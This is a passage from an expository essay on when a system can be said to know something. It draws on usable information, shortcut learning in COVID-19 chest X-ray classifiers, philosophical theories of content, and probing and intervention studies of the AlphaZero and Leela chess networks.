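The anticipating kart has already begun to steer right when the left turn appears, and it needs a few observations to recover. It still beats both other karts. The test compares each kart only with itself, so it doesn't penalise a kart for being slow. The kart with the recorder has more mutual information with the course than the anticipating kart, but it scores zero because nothing on the hard drive affects the steering.

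Researchers intervene on neural networks by changing the inner state and leaving the input alone. Flint's test does the reverse, keeping the inner state and changing the world around it. Both methods show whether behaviour depends on the match between the inner state and the world.

A real test would have to control for some weaknesses in this measure. A kart whose tyres have worn down on a rough course will be slower on a smooth one than a kart that started there, although worn tyres aren't knowledge. The test also misses abilities the kart already had. The anticipating kart's general ability to take corners helps it equally in both runs and cancels out, leaving only what it has picked up about this particular turn. To measure what a network learned in training, we would have to move the starting point back to before training and compare the network with one trained in the second environment.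 The result also depends on what we count as performance. If we score the robot vacuum on how much dust it collects, a model of human psychology that it doesn't use for cleaning won't affect the score.

Flint's own counterexample has the same structure as the vacuum's case. A ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coast as they sail along it, but the ship sinks and nobody uses the map. No action depended on the map, so under the fourth definition no knowledge accumulated on board. Flint thought this was wrong, since anyone who had boarded the ship would have seen the crew drawing an accurate map.

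### Information as a limit on choice

In a reply to Flint, John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, proposed a model in which information matters for action even before anyone acts. Economists usually describe an agent who chooses subject to constraints such as a budget. Wentworth suggested treating lack of information as one more constraint. Imagine that a medieval smith could choose an action separately for every way the world might be. If he can't distinguish two worlds, he has to do the same thing in both. In symbols, where $o(w)$ is what he can observe in world $w$ and $a(w)$ is what he does there,

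$$o(w) = o(w') \;\Rightarrow\; a(w) = a(w').$$

Suppose two kinds of iron are equally common and need different treatment. The right treatment yields 10 ploughs per batch and the wrong one yields 4. A smith who can't tell them apart will average 7, whichever treatment he picks. If someone hands him a slip of paper whose symbols differ with the kind of iron, he can average 10, so the paper is worth 3 ploughs a batch. But it helps only if he can act differently depending on what is written on it. If he can't read the script, the paper is useless to him, just as the go-kart's hard drive is useless to a controller that can't read it.

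Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, suggested starting instead with a broad definition, in which "knowledge" means mutual information alone, and adding conditions to reach the richer kinds. He accepted that every physical object would then have some knowledge. He defined know-how just as broadly, as an object's ability to take part successfully in some pattern, so that a screw "knows how" to fit a threaded hole of the right size. An object learns, relative to a goal, if experience tends to increase the range of situations in which it achieves that goal. Information is accessible relative to a goal if having it improves the object's ability to pursue that goal. If an event near a sleeping man only rearranges his cells slightly, and he never notices, he has information about the event, but it isn't accessible relative to any of his goals.

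Flint agreed that knowledge has a lot to do with being useful for a goal, but replied that we then have to say what a goal is. Nothing in his container was labelled as a goal. He also thought there was some objective difference between an ordinary rock and an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe in a form any intelligent species could decode. That difference seems to exist whatever the species wants.

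### Usable information

Both replies depend on whether something can read the information, and mutual information doesn't measure how hard it is to read. Chloe Thompson, another of Flint's readers, suggested measuring how much having the record as input shortens the shortest program that produces a fact. She soon noticed that this was the wrong quantity, since a record is often hard to use because of the time it takes, and even a very short program may take impossibly long to run.

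A better measure already existed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start by fixing what the reader is able to do. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a set of prediction rules. Each rule $f$ takes a record $x$, or no record at all ($\varnothing$), and assigns a probability to every possible value of $Y$. If the rule gave the true value $y$ a probability of $q$, its error is $-\log_2 q$ bits, which is small for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the lowest average error that any rule in the set can achieve:

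$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right].$$

The usable information, which they call predictive $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the improvement that the record brings:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The set $\mathcal{V}$ must allow the reader to ignore the record, so the value never falls below zero. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

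An encrypted record of two digits shows the difference. Let $A$ be 1 if a door is open and 0 if it is shut, with equal probability. A computer tosses a fair coin to choose a key $B$, which is 0 or 1, and stores it with $C$, which is 1 if $A$ and $B$ differ and 0 if they match. Together, the stored digits determine whether the door is open, so they carry 1 bit about it. But a reader that can use only one of them gets 0 bits, because each digit alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether the door is open or shut. A reader that multiplies the digits by weights, adds them up and converts the sum to a probability, as the simplest probes do, also gets 0 bits. If the computer then works out whether the two digits differ and stores the answer, either reader can extract the full bit from that one digit.

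The computation created usable information without adding mutual information, so the data processing inequality fails for a limited reader. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with RSA, a cipher in which anyone can encrypt a text but only the holder of a private key can feasibly decrypt it. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text from its encrypted version, so both versions have the same mutual information with any fact the text is about. But the encrypted version has almost no usable information for a program that reads ordinary language. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to the inner states of learning systems, where a highly nonlinear encoding of a property may have high total information but little that a later component can use.

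Xu and colleagues also tested the measure on synthetic videos, each with 20 frames of two moving digits. When the digits move by a fixed rule, every pair of frames has the same mutual information. With a neural network as the reader, the usable information generally fell as the frames got further apart, and the researchers could recover the order of frames less than nine apart. We would expect this if predicting further ahead is harder for that network.

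The measure is an average, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version for a single case. The earlier door sensor is right 90% of the time, and a reader might trust it to that extent. A correct reading then raises the probability of the true state from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of about 0.85 bits. A wrong one lowers it to 0.1, a loss of about 2.32 bits, and the reader would have done better to ignore the sensor. The average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, is the sensor's mutual information of about 0.53 bits. Dretske's strict definition does not allow for a signal that misleads a reader who interprets it sensibly, but the single-case version gives such a signal a negative value.

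### Which counterexamples this answers

The map in a computer's memory is no longer a problem, since a program that can read the file gets the information whether or not the file resembles what it maps. The case and the orbiting rock are mostly excluded too, because no person or ordinary machine can reconstruct a scene from excited electrons. A reader with unlimited instruments could, though, and for that reader the rock would be full of usable information. When a computer draws a diagram of its own processor, it makes the layout usable to programs that couldn't have read it from the hardware, as long as the layout is one of several possible ones.

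The recorder is a harder case because whether its videos contain more usable information than a compact model seems to depend on the reader and the question. For a vacuum whose motor controller can handle only a few numbers, the videos contain practically no usable information about human psychology, while a compact model of human psychology might contain a lot. For a powerful vision program, the videos may contain more than the model. Nobody can therefore report how much a region knows without stating the reader and the question. The four conditions for informational knowledge specify the system itself as the reader, because they require its own later operations to extract the information. A recording kart therefore fails the second condition even if an engineer could learn the whole course from its hard drive.

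An inspector who reads the vacuum's memory with something other than the vacuum's own circuits can be badly misled. Xu and colleagues studied methods for hiding a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a family of programs. On three datasets, the methods worked well against the family used in training and failed against other families. An inspector could miss a model that the vacuum's circuits read easily by using too weak a program, or use a strong one and find "knowledge" that the vacuum has no means of using.

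The ship's map has plenty of usable information for any sailor, and the sinking doesn't change that. Charlie Steiner, another reader of Flint's post, said we call the map knowledge because we expect people nearby to be able to read it, even before we have seen anyone use it. But usable information measures only prediction. It shows that someone could read the map, and connecting that reading to action takes a further step.

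### A capacity to guide action

A further requirement is a capacity to guide action, whether or not the system ever exercises it. If the crew had needed to find a sheltered bay in fog an hour before the storm, they would have steered by the map, and a different map would have led them to steer differently. They had this ability while the ship was afloat, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. In a comment on the first post, Flint made the example stricter by supposing that the ship is certain to be destroyed, so the map has no chance of being useful. The capacity is still there, because it depends on the state of the ship and crew, not on the coming weather.

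This would also bring the third condition closer to Stalnaker's looser formula. Under the current condition, a crew that has had no occasion to use its map does not count as having knowledge. It seems better to accept a capacity for guidance as enough in such cases, and to treat actual guidance as the clearest evidence of that capacity.

We then have to restrict what counts as a capacity, or the recorder will qualify as having knowledge after all. An engineer could connect the go-kart's hard drive to its steering and write a program that reads it. But that would give the kart a new capacity, whereas the crew needed no new equipment or training to follow their map. A thermostat with its wires cut is like the kart, since it cannot control the furnace until somebody repairs it. Other cases fall somewhere in between, such as a crew that has locked its map in a chest and lost the key, or a program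 that could extract a fact from its memory after a week of computation.

Counting capacities also makes knowledge harder to detect. A vacuum with a model of human psychology, and circuits that could act on it, has the capacity even if it has only ever cleaned floors. Watching it clean will not reveal this capacity, and neither will the kidnapping test if the substitute rooms give the vacuum no reason to use the model. An inspector would have to create a situation in which the model matters, or alter the model and check whether the vacuum's plans for such a situation change.

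## A chest X-ray classifier: what a learned regularity is about

To apply the four conditions, we have to name the fact a system is supposed to know. This was easy for the thermostat, but a state that helps a trained network answer correctly may vary with several facts at once.

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers trained many networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, argued that most of the success of such networks came from medically irrelevant differences between collections of images. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021, according to the Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington.

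Researchers call this failing "shortcut learning". A network has learned a shortcut if it relies on something that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no causal connection to the task. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists medical examples, including hospital-specific markers, traces of a particular scanner, and demographic traits that happen to correlate with a disease.

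### Disease and source in the same images

DeGrave and his coauthors copied the way earlier teams had assembled their data. In their first dataset, the positive images all came from one collection, 408 X-rays of 262 patients that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites. The negative images were 112,120 X-rays, all from a single hospital in the United States.

The second dataset was meant to be better. Its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images came from the same region of Spain, and the same research team published both collections. But the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

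The main network was a DenseNet-121, a common type of image classifier. The researchers trained it first on ordinary photographs and then on one of the X-ray datasets, and tested it on new images from both X-ray datasets. They kept all of a patient's images in the same part of the data, so the network couldn't score well by recognising patients. Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from that dataset, but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on their own dataset and badly on the other.

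There are two explanations for the high scores on familiar collections. The networks might have had information about the disease, or about where the image came from. Let $D$ be 1 if the patient has COVID-19 and 0 if not, and let $S$ be 1 if the image comes from the positive collection and 0 if it comes from the negative one. If the labels are correct, $D = S$ for every image in the dataset, so any inner state $Z$ of the network satisfies

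$$I(Z;D) = I(Z;S).$$

No test on images from that dataset can separate the two explanations, however many images it uses.

Testing the network at another hospital can show whether its state registers an image's source or damage to the lungs. Suppose half of the new hospital's patients have the disease and all its images look alike apart from the patients' lungs. A state that registers only the source will be the same for every image, so it will carry 0 bits about the disease and the network will do no better than chance. A state that registers lung damage should keep most of its information about the disease. The actual networks fell between these extremes, so they had not simply learned to detect COVID-19.

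The researchers checked some other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better, so the size of the network probably did not cause it. The label "positive" also meant different things in the two datasets, since the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some infected patients may have had normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

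The performance that remained at new hospitals isn't all evidence of medical knowledge either. At those hospitals, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and either may correlate with the disease at both the original and new hospitals. In both datasets, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. A test at one other hospital can therefore miss a shortcut that also works there.

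### Which features drove the output

To find the shortcuts, the researchers computed saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, and the letters radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side.

The researchers then trained other networks to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but they also changed the side markers and the borders of the image. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class, which shows that the alterations included most of what the classifiers used, but not how much each alteration mattered.

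The researchers got more direct evidence by swapping the side markers between one pair of images and changing nothing else. They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of COVID-19 divided by the probability of its absence. The negative image's log odds rose by 13.85 and the positive image's fell by 5.63. With natural logarithms, a rise of 13.85 would turn odds of a thousand to one against the disease into about a thousand to one in favour. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the score.

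These interventions on the input bear on the third condition, and they show that the markers guided the output. The saliency maps and the altered lungs don't rule out that the networks also used some information about the disease.

### Shortcuts in more recent medical networks

Medical networks have become much larger since then, but researchers still find shortcuts in them. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used a program that adds a chosen abnormality to a real X-ray and is designed to leave the rest of the patient's anatomy unchanged. They gave the edited images to four existing networks that each test for many conditions. In all four, adding one abnormality changed the predictions for others. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the prediction for a hernia. Even in the network least prone to this, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for all the other conditions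 by 20 to 58 percentiles.

Some of these changes may have been correct. The editing program often enlarged the heart without being instructed to, in 35–50% of cases for most abnormalities, and a good network should detect that. But radiologists found few other medically unrelated additions, so unrequested additions probably don't explain the whole pattern. When Cooke and colleagues trained a network on edited images alongside real ones, it relied on these shortcuts much less and usually became more accurate. It also developed a slight tendency towards the opposite error, missing one condition when another was present, because each edited image showed only one added condition.

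The evidence from probes is weaker. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text. One of their targets was collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain, so a drain in the image can indicate the diagnosis. They attached 17 simple probes at different depths of the image network and trained them to detect the condition. The final probe would rank a random positive image above a random negative one 84.0% of the time among patients with drains, and 81.2% among those without. This gap is small, and the probes may have learned to rely on drains even if MedCLIP's own outputs do not. The drain labels were also unreliable. Of five images the researchers checked that were labelled as having no drain, three had one.

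*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of large medical models that others adapt to particular tasks, makes the same point about reading the hospital off a model's inner states. It also describes an experiment in which Zhang added a step to UNI, a model for microscope images of tissue, that filtered out most of the information about the hospital. Detection of the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579 on the same ranking measure, where 0.5 is chance, while detection of disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. UNI's states therefore carried information about disease that did not depend on the hospital. Nobody could have shown this with the first COVID-19 dataset alone, because removing all information about the source would also have removed all information about the label.

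### Correlation and acquired function

In philosophy, a state's content is what the state is about. If correlation alone fixes content, a positive output in the first dataset is equally about the disease, the source and any other feature that perfectly distinguishes the collections. Including more hospitals would favour the markers, but then the content depends on which hospitals we include. Dretske's 1981 requirement of a lawful connection would also favour the markers, since no law connects a style of lettering with a virus. Either way, as with the robot's stuck bumper, correlation alone makes it hard to say that a false alarm is wrong about the patient.

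Later theories therefore appeal to what a state is for. In the 1980s, Ruth Millikan proposed that a state's content is the condition that must hold if the parts of the system that use the state are to succeed in the normal way. Dretske's later theory, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), starts from what a state indicates. If learning puts a state in control of some behaviour because the state indicates a certain condition, the state acquires the function of indicating that condition.

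The two can give different results when someone moves a system to a new place. Dretske discussed marine bacteria from the northern hemisphere that contain tiny magnets. The magnets guide them toward magnetic north and so downward, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. If someone moves them to the southern hemisphere, the same mechanism takes them up to the surface. Millikan held that the magnet represents the direction of oxygen-poor water, because the bacterium needs such water to survive, so in the south the magnet misrepresents. Dretske pointed out that we could equally say the magnet's function is to indicate the magnetic field, in which case it also works in the south.

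A classifier that is moved to a new hospital is in a similar position. On Millikan's view, its later layers succeed when the image is positive, so an inner state that responds to a marker means "positive" and is false when a healthy patient's image has that marker. On Dretske's view, the state is more naturally about markers, because training connected sensitivity to markers to the output. The state is then correct about the healthy patient's image, even though it leads to a wrong diagnosis.

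Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) offers a way to choose. Shea identifies a system's task as an outcome that the system produces robustly and that evolution or learning from feedback has stabilised. A state's content is the correlation that most directly explains how the system performs that task. If the classifier's task is to detect COVID-19, its correlation with the disease explains its success directly, and its correlation with the markers helps only because the markers correlate with the disease. So Shea's theory probably gives the same answer as Millikan's here.

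But this assumes that we already know the task. Oxygen kills the bacteria and a compass direction does not, so their survival gives a reason to prefer one content over the other. The classifier's training gives no such reason. The loss function compared its output only with the labels, and a network that sorted the images purely by collection would have received the same score. The function the classifier acquired in training could be to detect the disease or to detect which collection an image came from. To choose between them, we have to consider why people gave the images those labels.

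### Content from the labels

Cappelen and Dever (2021) do bring in those people in *Making AI Intelligible*. Their main example is an invented network called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant named Lucie a score of 550. The bank turns her down, and she asks why the number is an assessment of her creditworthiness at all. The bank shows her the network's connections and calculations, but they don't answer her question. Cappelen and Dever compare this to searching a banknote's molecules for whatever makes it valuable. They defend externalism, the view that content depends partly on a system's history and surroundings.

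Cappelen and Dever adapt Saul Kripke's account of names. On that account, "Paris" refers to Paris because somebody once gave the city that name and later speakers passed it on, even if some of those speakers have false beliefs about the city. Nobody names anything for SmartCredit, but people labelled its training cases as high or low risk, and training adjusted it to match those labels. Cappelen and Dever propose that this process anchors its output to the property of being high risk.

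They then ask what happens if a programmer wrongly labels three people, A, B and C, as high risk. If the output is about whatever the cases with that label share, it means something like "high risk, or one of A, B and C". If it is about what the programmer intended to mark, it means "high risk". On the first account, the X-ray classifier's output could again be about either the disease or the source of the images, because the positive images share both. On the second, it is about the disease, though it may be unclear whether the labeller meant infection or visible damage to the lungs.

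To choose between such versions, Cappelen and Dever recommend the theory of content that would give the system's users the most knowledge. This has an awkward result for the classifier, because doctors at a new hospital will form many false beliefs if they read its output as "COVID-19", and more true beliefs, but useless ones, if they read it as a report on side markers. Cappelen and Dever accept that the answer depends on where and for what purpose people use a system.

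The classifier's positive output seems most naturally read as being about COVID-19, because people made and labelled it for that purpose. But it can be about the disease without being knowledge of it, just as a false sentence about Vienna is still about Vienna. If the output is about COVID-19, the classifier often misrepresents patients at new hospitals. On the reading that favours Dretske's later view, its inner states represent markers correctly and someone draws a bad conclusion from them. The two readings differ about where the error is, but neither makes the network a reliable detector of the disease.

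The four conditions give the same result only if we choose the right range of situations. Within the first dataset, any state of the network that varies with an image's source also varies with the disease, so the network seems to meet all four conditions for knowing who has COVID-19. The range has to include cases where the disease varies but the source doesn't, such as a sick and a healthy patient at the same hospital, because a classifier that detects a disease would change its output with the patient's health even if everything else stayed the same. It is harder to say how much further the range must extend, and the same question arises for Go programs that lose to weak players. With these cases included, the classifier knows a good deal about the source of an image and at best a little about the disease.

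### What people can learn from a network

What people can learn about a disease from such a network is a separate question. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the answer depends less on how well they understand the network's inner workings than on the evidence connecting it to what it models. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

Sullivan compares three networks whose inner workings are equally hard to understand. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, called Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 patients and predicts 78 medical problems. It was unexpectedly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected the reason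 was that doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having been tested was little evidence that a patient would have the disease. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. Its predictions can suggest hypotheses, but they don't yet explain why patients fall ill.

The third network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Its makers took its success as support for the theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, and other research counted against the theory. Even accurate predictions couldn't show that hormones were the cause.

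Doctors knew that COVID-19 can cloud the lungs, but there was no evidence that the networks relied mainly on this clouding, and the marker experiments gave reasons to doubt that they did. A doctor who took the networks' high scores as proof that X-rays contain new signs of COVID-19 would have been drawing a conclusion about the disease from facts about how people had assembled the images.

Sullivan's question is about what users understand, so its answer can change while the network stays the same. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise collecting both positive and negative images at every hospital. Suppose a team does this, and the resulting network responds to the lungs reliably across hospitals. The network can then meet the four conditions before anyone has checked what it responds to, but its users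 would still lack good grounds for relying on it. A later study of the same network could supply those grounds.

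## Chess networks: evaluations that choose moves

The chest X-ray classifier learned from labels people had given to images, and in the first COVID-19 dataset those labels couldn't separate the disease from the source of the image. A program that learns chess by playing against itself needs no such labels, because the rules of chess determine who has won. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned this way and became stronger than any human player. Researchers have since looked inside AlphaZero and a similar network, Leela, for information about the current position and future moves.

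### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search program. The network takes a position and produces a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, a single number that estimates the final result for the player whose turn it is (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). A shared body of 20 layers feeds two separate sets of final layers, called heads, one for each output.

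The search program, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations. For each move in the tree it stores $N$, the number of times it has followed that move, and $Q$, the average of the values it found beyond it. At every position it follows the move with the highest score

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum N}}{1+N},$$

where $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $\sum N$ adds up the visits to all moves in that position, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network considers likely but the search has hardly tried. It shrinks as the visits to a move increase.

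Suppose $c = 1.5$ and the search has followed one move 40 times and another 5 times, so that $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.7$.

| Move | $Q$ | $P$ | $N$ | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.6 | 40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The search follows B next, although A has the better average and twice the probability. The other 10% of the probability is spread over many untried moves, whose bonuses are too small to matter. When the search reaches a position new to the tree, it runs the network on that position and includes the resulting value in the averages of all the moves on the path, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes training runs in which the program made 800 such passes before each move. It then generally played the most-visited move, but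 it chose the first thirty moves of each game partly at random, for variety.

AlphaZero starts with random weights and trains on games it plays against itself. For each position in these games, the training program adjusts the policy towards the share of visits that the search gave each move, and the value towards the result of the game. The search usually plays slightly better than the policy alone, so training the policy to match it tends to improve the network, which in turn improves the search.

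### Probing for human concepts

The network's training included no human games, so it was an open question whether anything in the network would correspond to the concepts chess players use. McGrath and colleagues trained probes to look for these concepts. They took some, such as the balance of material, king safety, mobility, threats and the overall score, from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that scored positions with formulas its programmers had written. They added 116 simpler ones, such as whether a position contains a fork or a pin, and various features of the pawns. They trained a separate probe for every concept, at every layer and at many points in the network's training. They used up to 100,000 positions from human games to train the probes and tested them on others.

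The network's input already contains the whole board, so later layers cannot add information about a concept. They can only make it easier to read, and McGrath and colleagues interpret their probes in this way. They therefore compared each probe with one trained directly on the input. For concepts with a numerical value they measured success by

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2},$$

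where $c_m$ is the concept's true value in position $m$, $\hat{c}_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the average value. A probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

Many concepts became easier to read at around step 32,000 of the million training steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. For Stockfish's overall score, $r^2$ was very low early on, passed 0.75 by step 64,000 when measured after ten layers, and levelled off at about step 128,000. A second training run gave very similar results. Early in training, material was the main predictor of the value output, and king safety and mobility became important only much later.

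The layers in which a concept can be read give some idea of what the network does with it. An opponent's threat to checkmate on the next move became easier to read layer by layer, so the network must compute some consequences of moves that have not been played. In well-trained networks, the difference in piece counts was easiest to read in an early layer and much harder later. The later layers may use this information and then discard it, or they may store it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

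The researchers also examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe rated White's position too highly, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because Stockfish's search continues until an exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to allow for what comes next.

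Probes for pawn concepts did badly more often than probes for other concepts, so there is less evidence that a chess network knows that Black's pawn structure is weak than that it knows of a threat of checkmate. But the failure may come from the probes, which could use only a small part of each layer's activations, while pawns are usually spread across the board.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation and don't show that the network uses a concept. They also explain that interventions are difficult in chess because an experimenter can't always change one concept without changing another. If a queen shields its king from a rook, for example, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check.

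### Look-ahead inside the Leela network

Leela Chess Zero is an engine similar to AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies its policy with search switched off. The network then runs only once per position, so any calculation of future moves must happen within its 15 layers. It still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

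This network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads pass information between squares. The Othello models have to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, but Leela receives it directly, so the researchers could concentrate on what Leela computes about later positions.

To find positions that are hard to judge without calculation, they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line, and removed those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong. This left about 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though no piece goes to h4 until White's second move.

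For each puzzle, the researchers made an altered position by changing one small thing, such as adding or removing a piece. They selected changes that had a large effect on Leela's choice and little effect on the weaker network's, to target whatever Leela computes that the weaker network doesn't. They then ran Leela on the original position, but overwrote its activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. Overwriting the layer 10 activations for the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the landing square of the first move also matter at some layers. Overwriting the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

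The researchers also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. One attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the landing square of the second move to that of the first. Setting this one connection to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Other heads link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In puzzles that continued past the second move, the researchers blocked the heads for the piece making that move from passing on information from the move's landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A simple probe also identified the landing square of the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network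 with random weights.

The activations therefore carry information about a future move, and later layers use that information in choosing the current one. This is stronger evidence than probes alone could give, but it covers only difficult puzzles that Leela solves. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply didn't land on the same square as the first move. In most of the selected puzzles the reply did land there, usually because the player had sacrificed a piece.

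*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the study to the player's third and fourth moves. The third move affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. A probe read the fourth move poorly, though better than in a random network, and that move seems close to the limit of what the network computes. The effects depended heavily on which moves landed on the same square and on whether the line ended in checkmate. In puzzles where the first three moves landed on three different squares, no attention head was very important.

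Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves to which Leela gave roughly equal probability. Overwriting the landing square of the second move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, as we would expect if the network compares the two lines. Cruz could not tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Either would count as informational knowledge, as long as the information guides the choice. But pattern matching may make the network less reliable, since learned patterns would be more likely to fail in an unusual position.

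### Solutions that the last layers override

A network can compute the right move and still choose a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They took the activations after each layer, skipped the remaining layers, and passed the result to the policy head to see which move it would rank first. In many puzzles, which they called "forgotten puzzles", the correct move ranked first after a middle layer but not in the final output. Using selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, along with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

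The look-ahead seems to work normally in forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the second move is again unusually influential, and a probe can identify the move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one example, cutting the connection in layer 12 reduced the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the information was affecting the output, but something else outweighed it.

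Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. The correct move led to a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network instead chose a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. To test this, the researchers shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. They derived the direction of the shift from ordinary positions rather than puzzles. With this shift, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved. Shifts in random directions had much less effect. The researchers don't know how the network implements the preference, and they tried these interventions on only one network.

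The preference for cautious moves is not a defect in most games. In a tournament between policies read from different layers, the full network was rated 2268, while the policy read just before the last layer was rated 1670. Puzzles are unusual positions in which the cautious move is often wrong.

When the researchers ran the self-play search on forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the visits on average. The policy is trained to match those visits, so the training objective didn't favor the wrong moves either. The network had probably not been trained on these positions, and it chose moves by a learned pattern that usually works.

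In forgotten puzzles, the information about the winning line changes the probabilities but usually not the move. If the relevant behaviour is the move, the network on its own fails the third condition. An observer who judged only by the move would also miss information that the network has.

### Teaching the network's concepts to grandmasters

Probes for human concepts can find only what people already have words for. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that chess players might not have. They used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions and extracted candidate concepts from the network's activations without naming them in advance. They kept a candidate only if another network could learn it from example positions and a mathematical comparison with human games suggested that it was new. They then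 showed example positions to four of the world's top grandmasters.

The grandmasters did better on puzzles after studying these examples, which the researchers took as evidence that people can understand and apply the concepts. But the puzzles before and after were different, and the second set may have been easier for a particular player. The study describes no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other positions. The researchers used this kind of control only for the network that learned the concepts, which they also trained on random positions. The grandmasters' gains may therefore come partly from practice or chance.

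If the result holds up, it would be evidence that these activations carry information about chess and not only about AlphaZero's own habits. A grandmaster who learns a real chess concept can use it against any opponent, whereas a doctor who studied the images the X-ray classifier scored highest would learn about side markers, which are no help at another hospital. However, a grandmaster could learn the concept from AlphaZero's moves even if the network didn't understand it, just as Sullivan's doctors could learn from a model that isn't a knower.

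### Nagel's argument from learning

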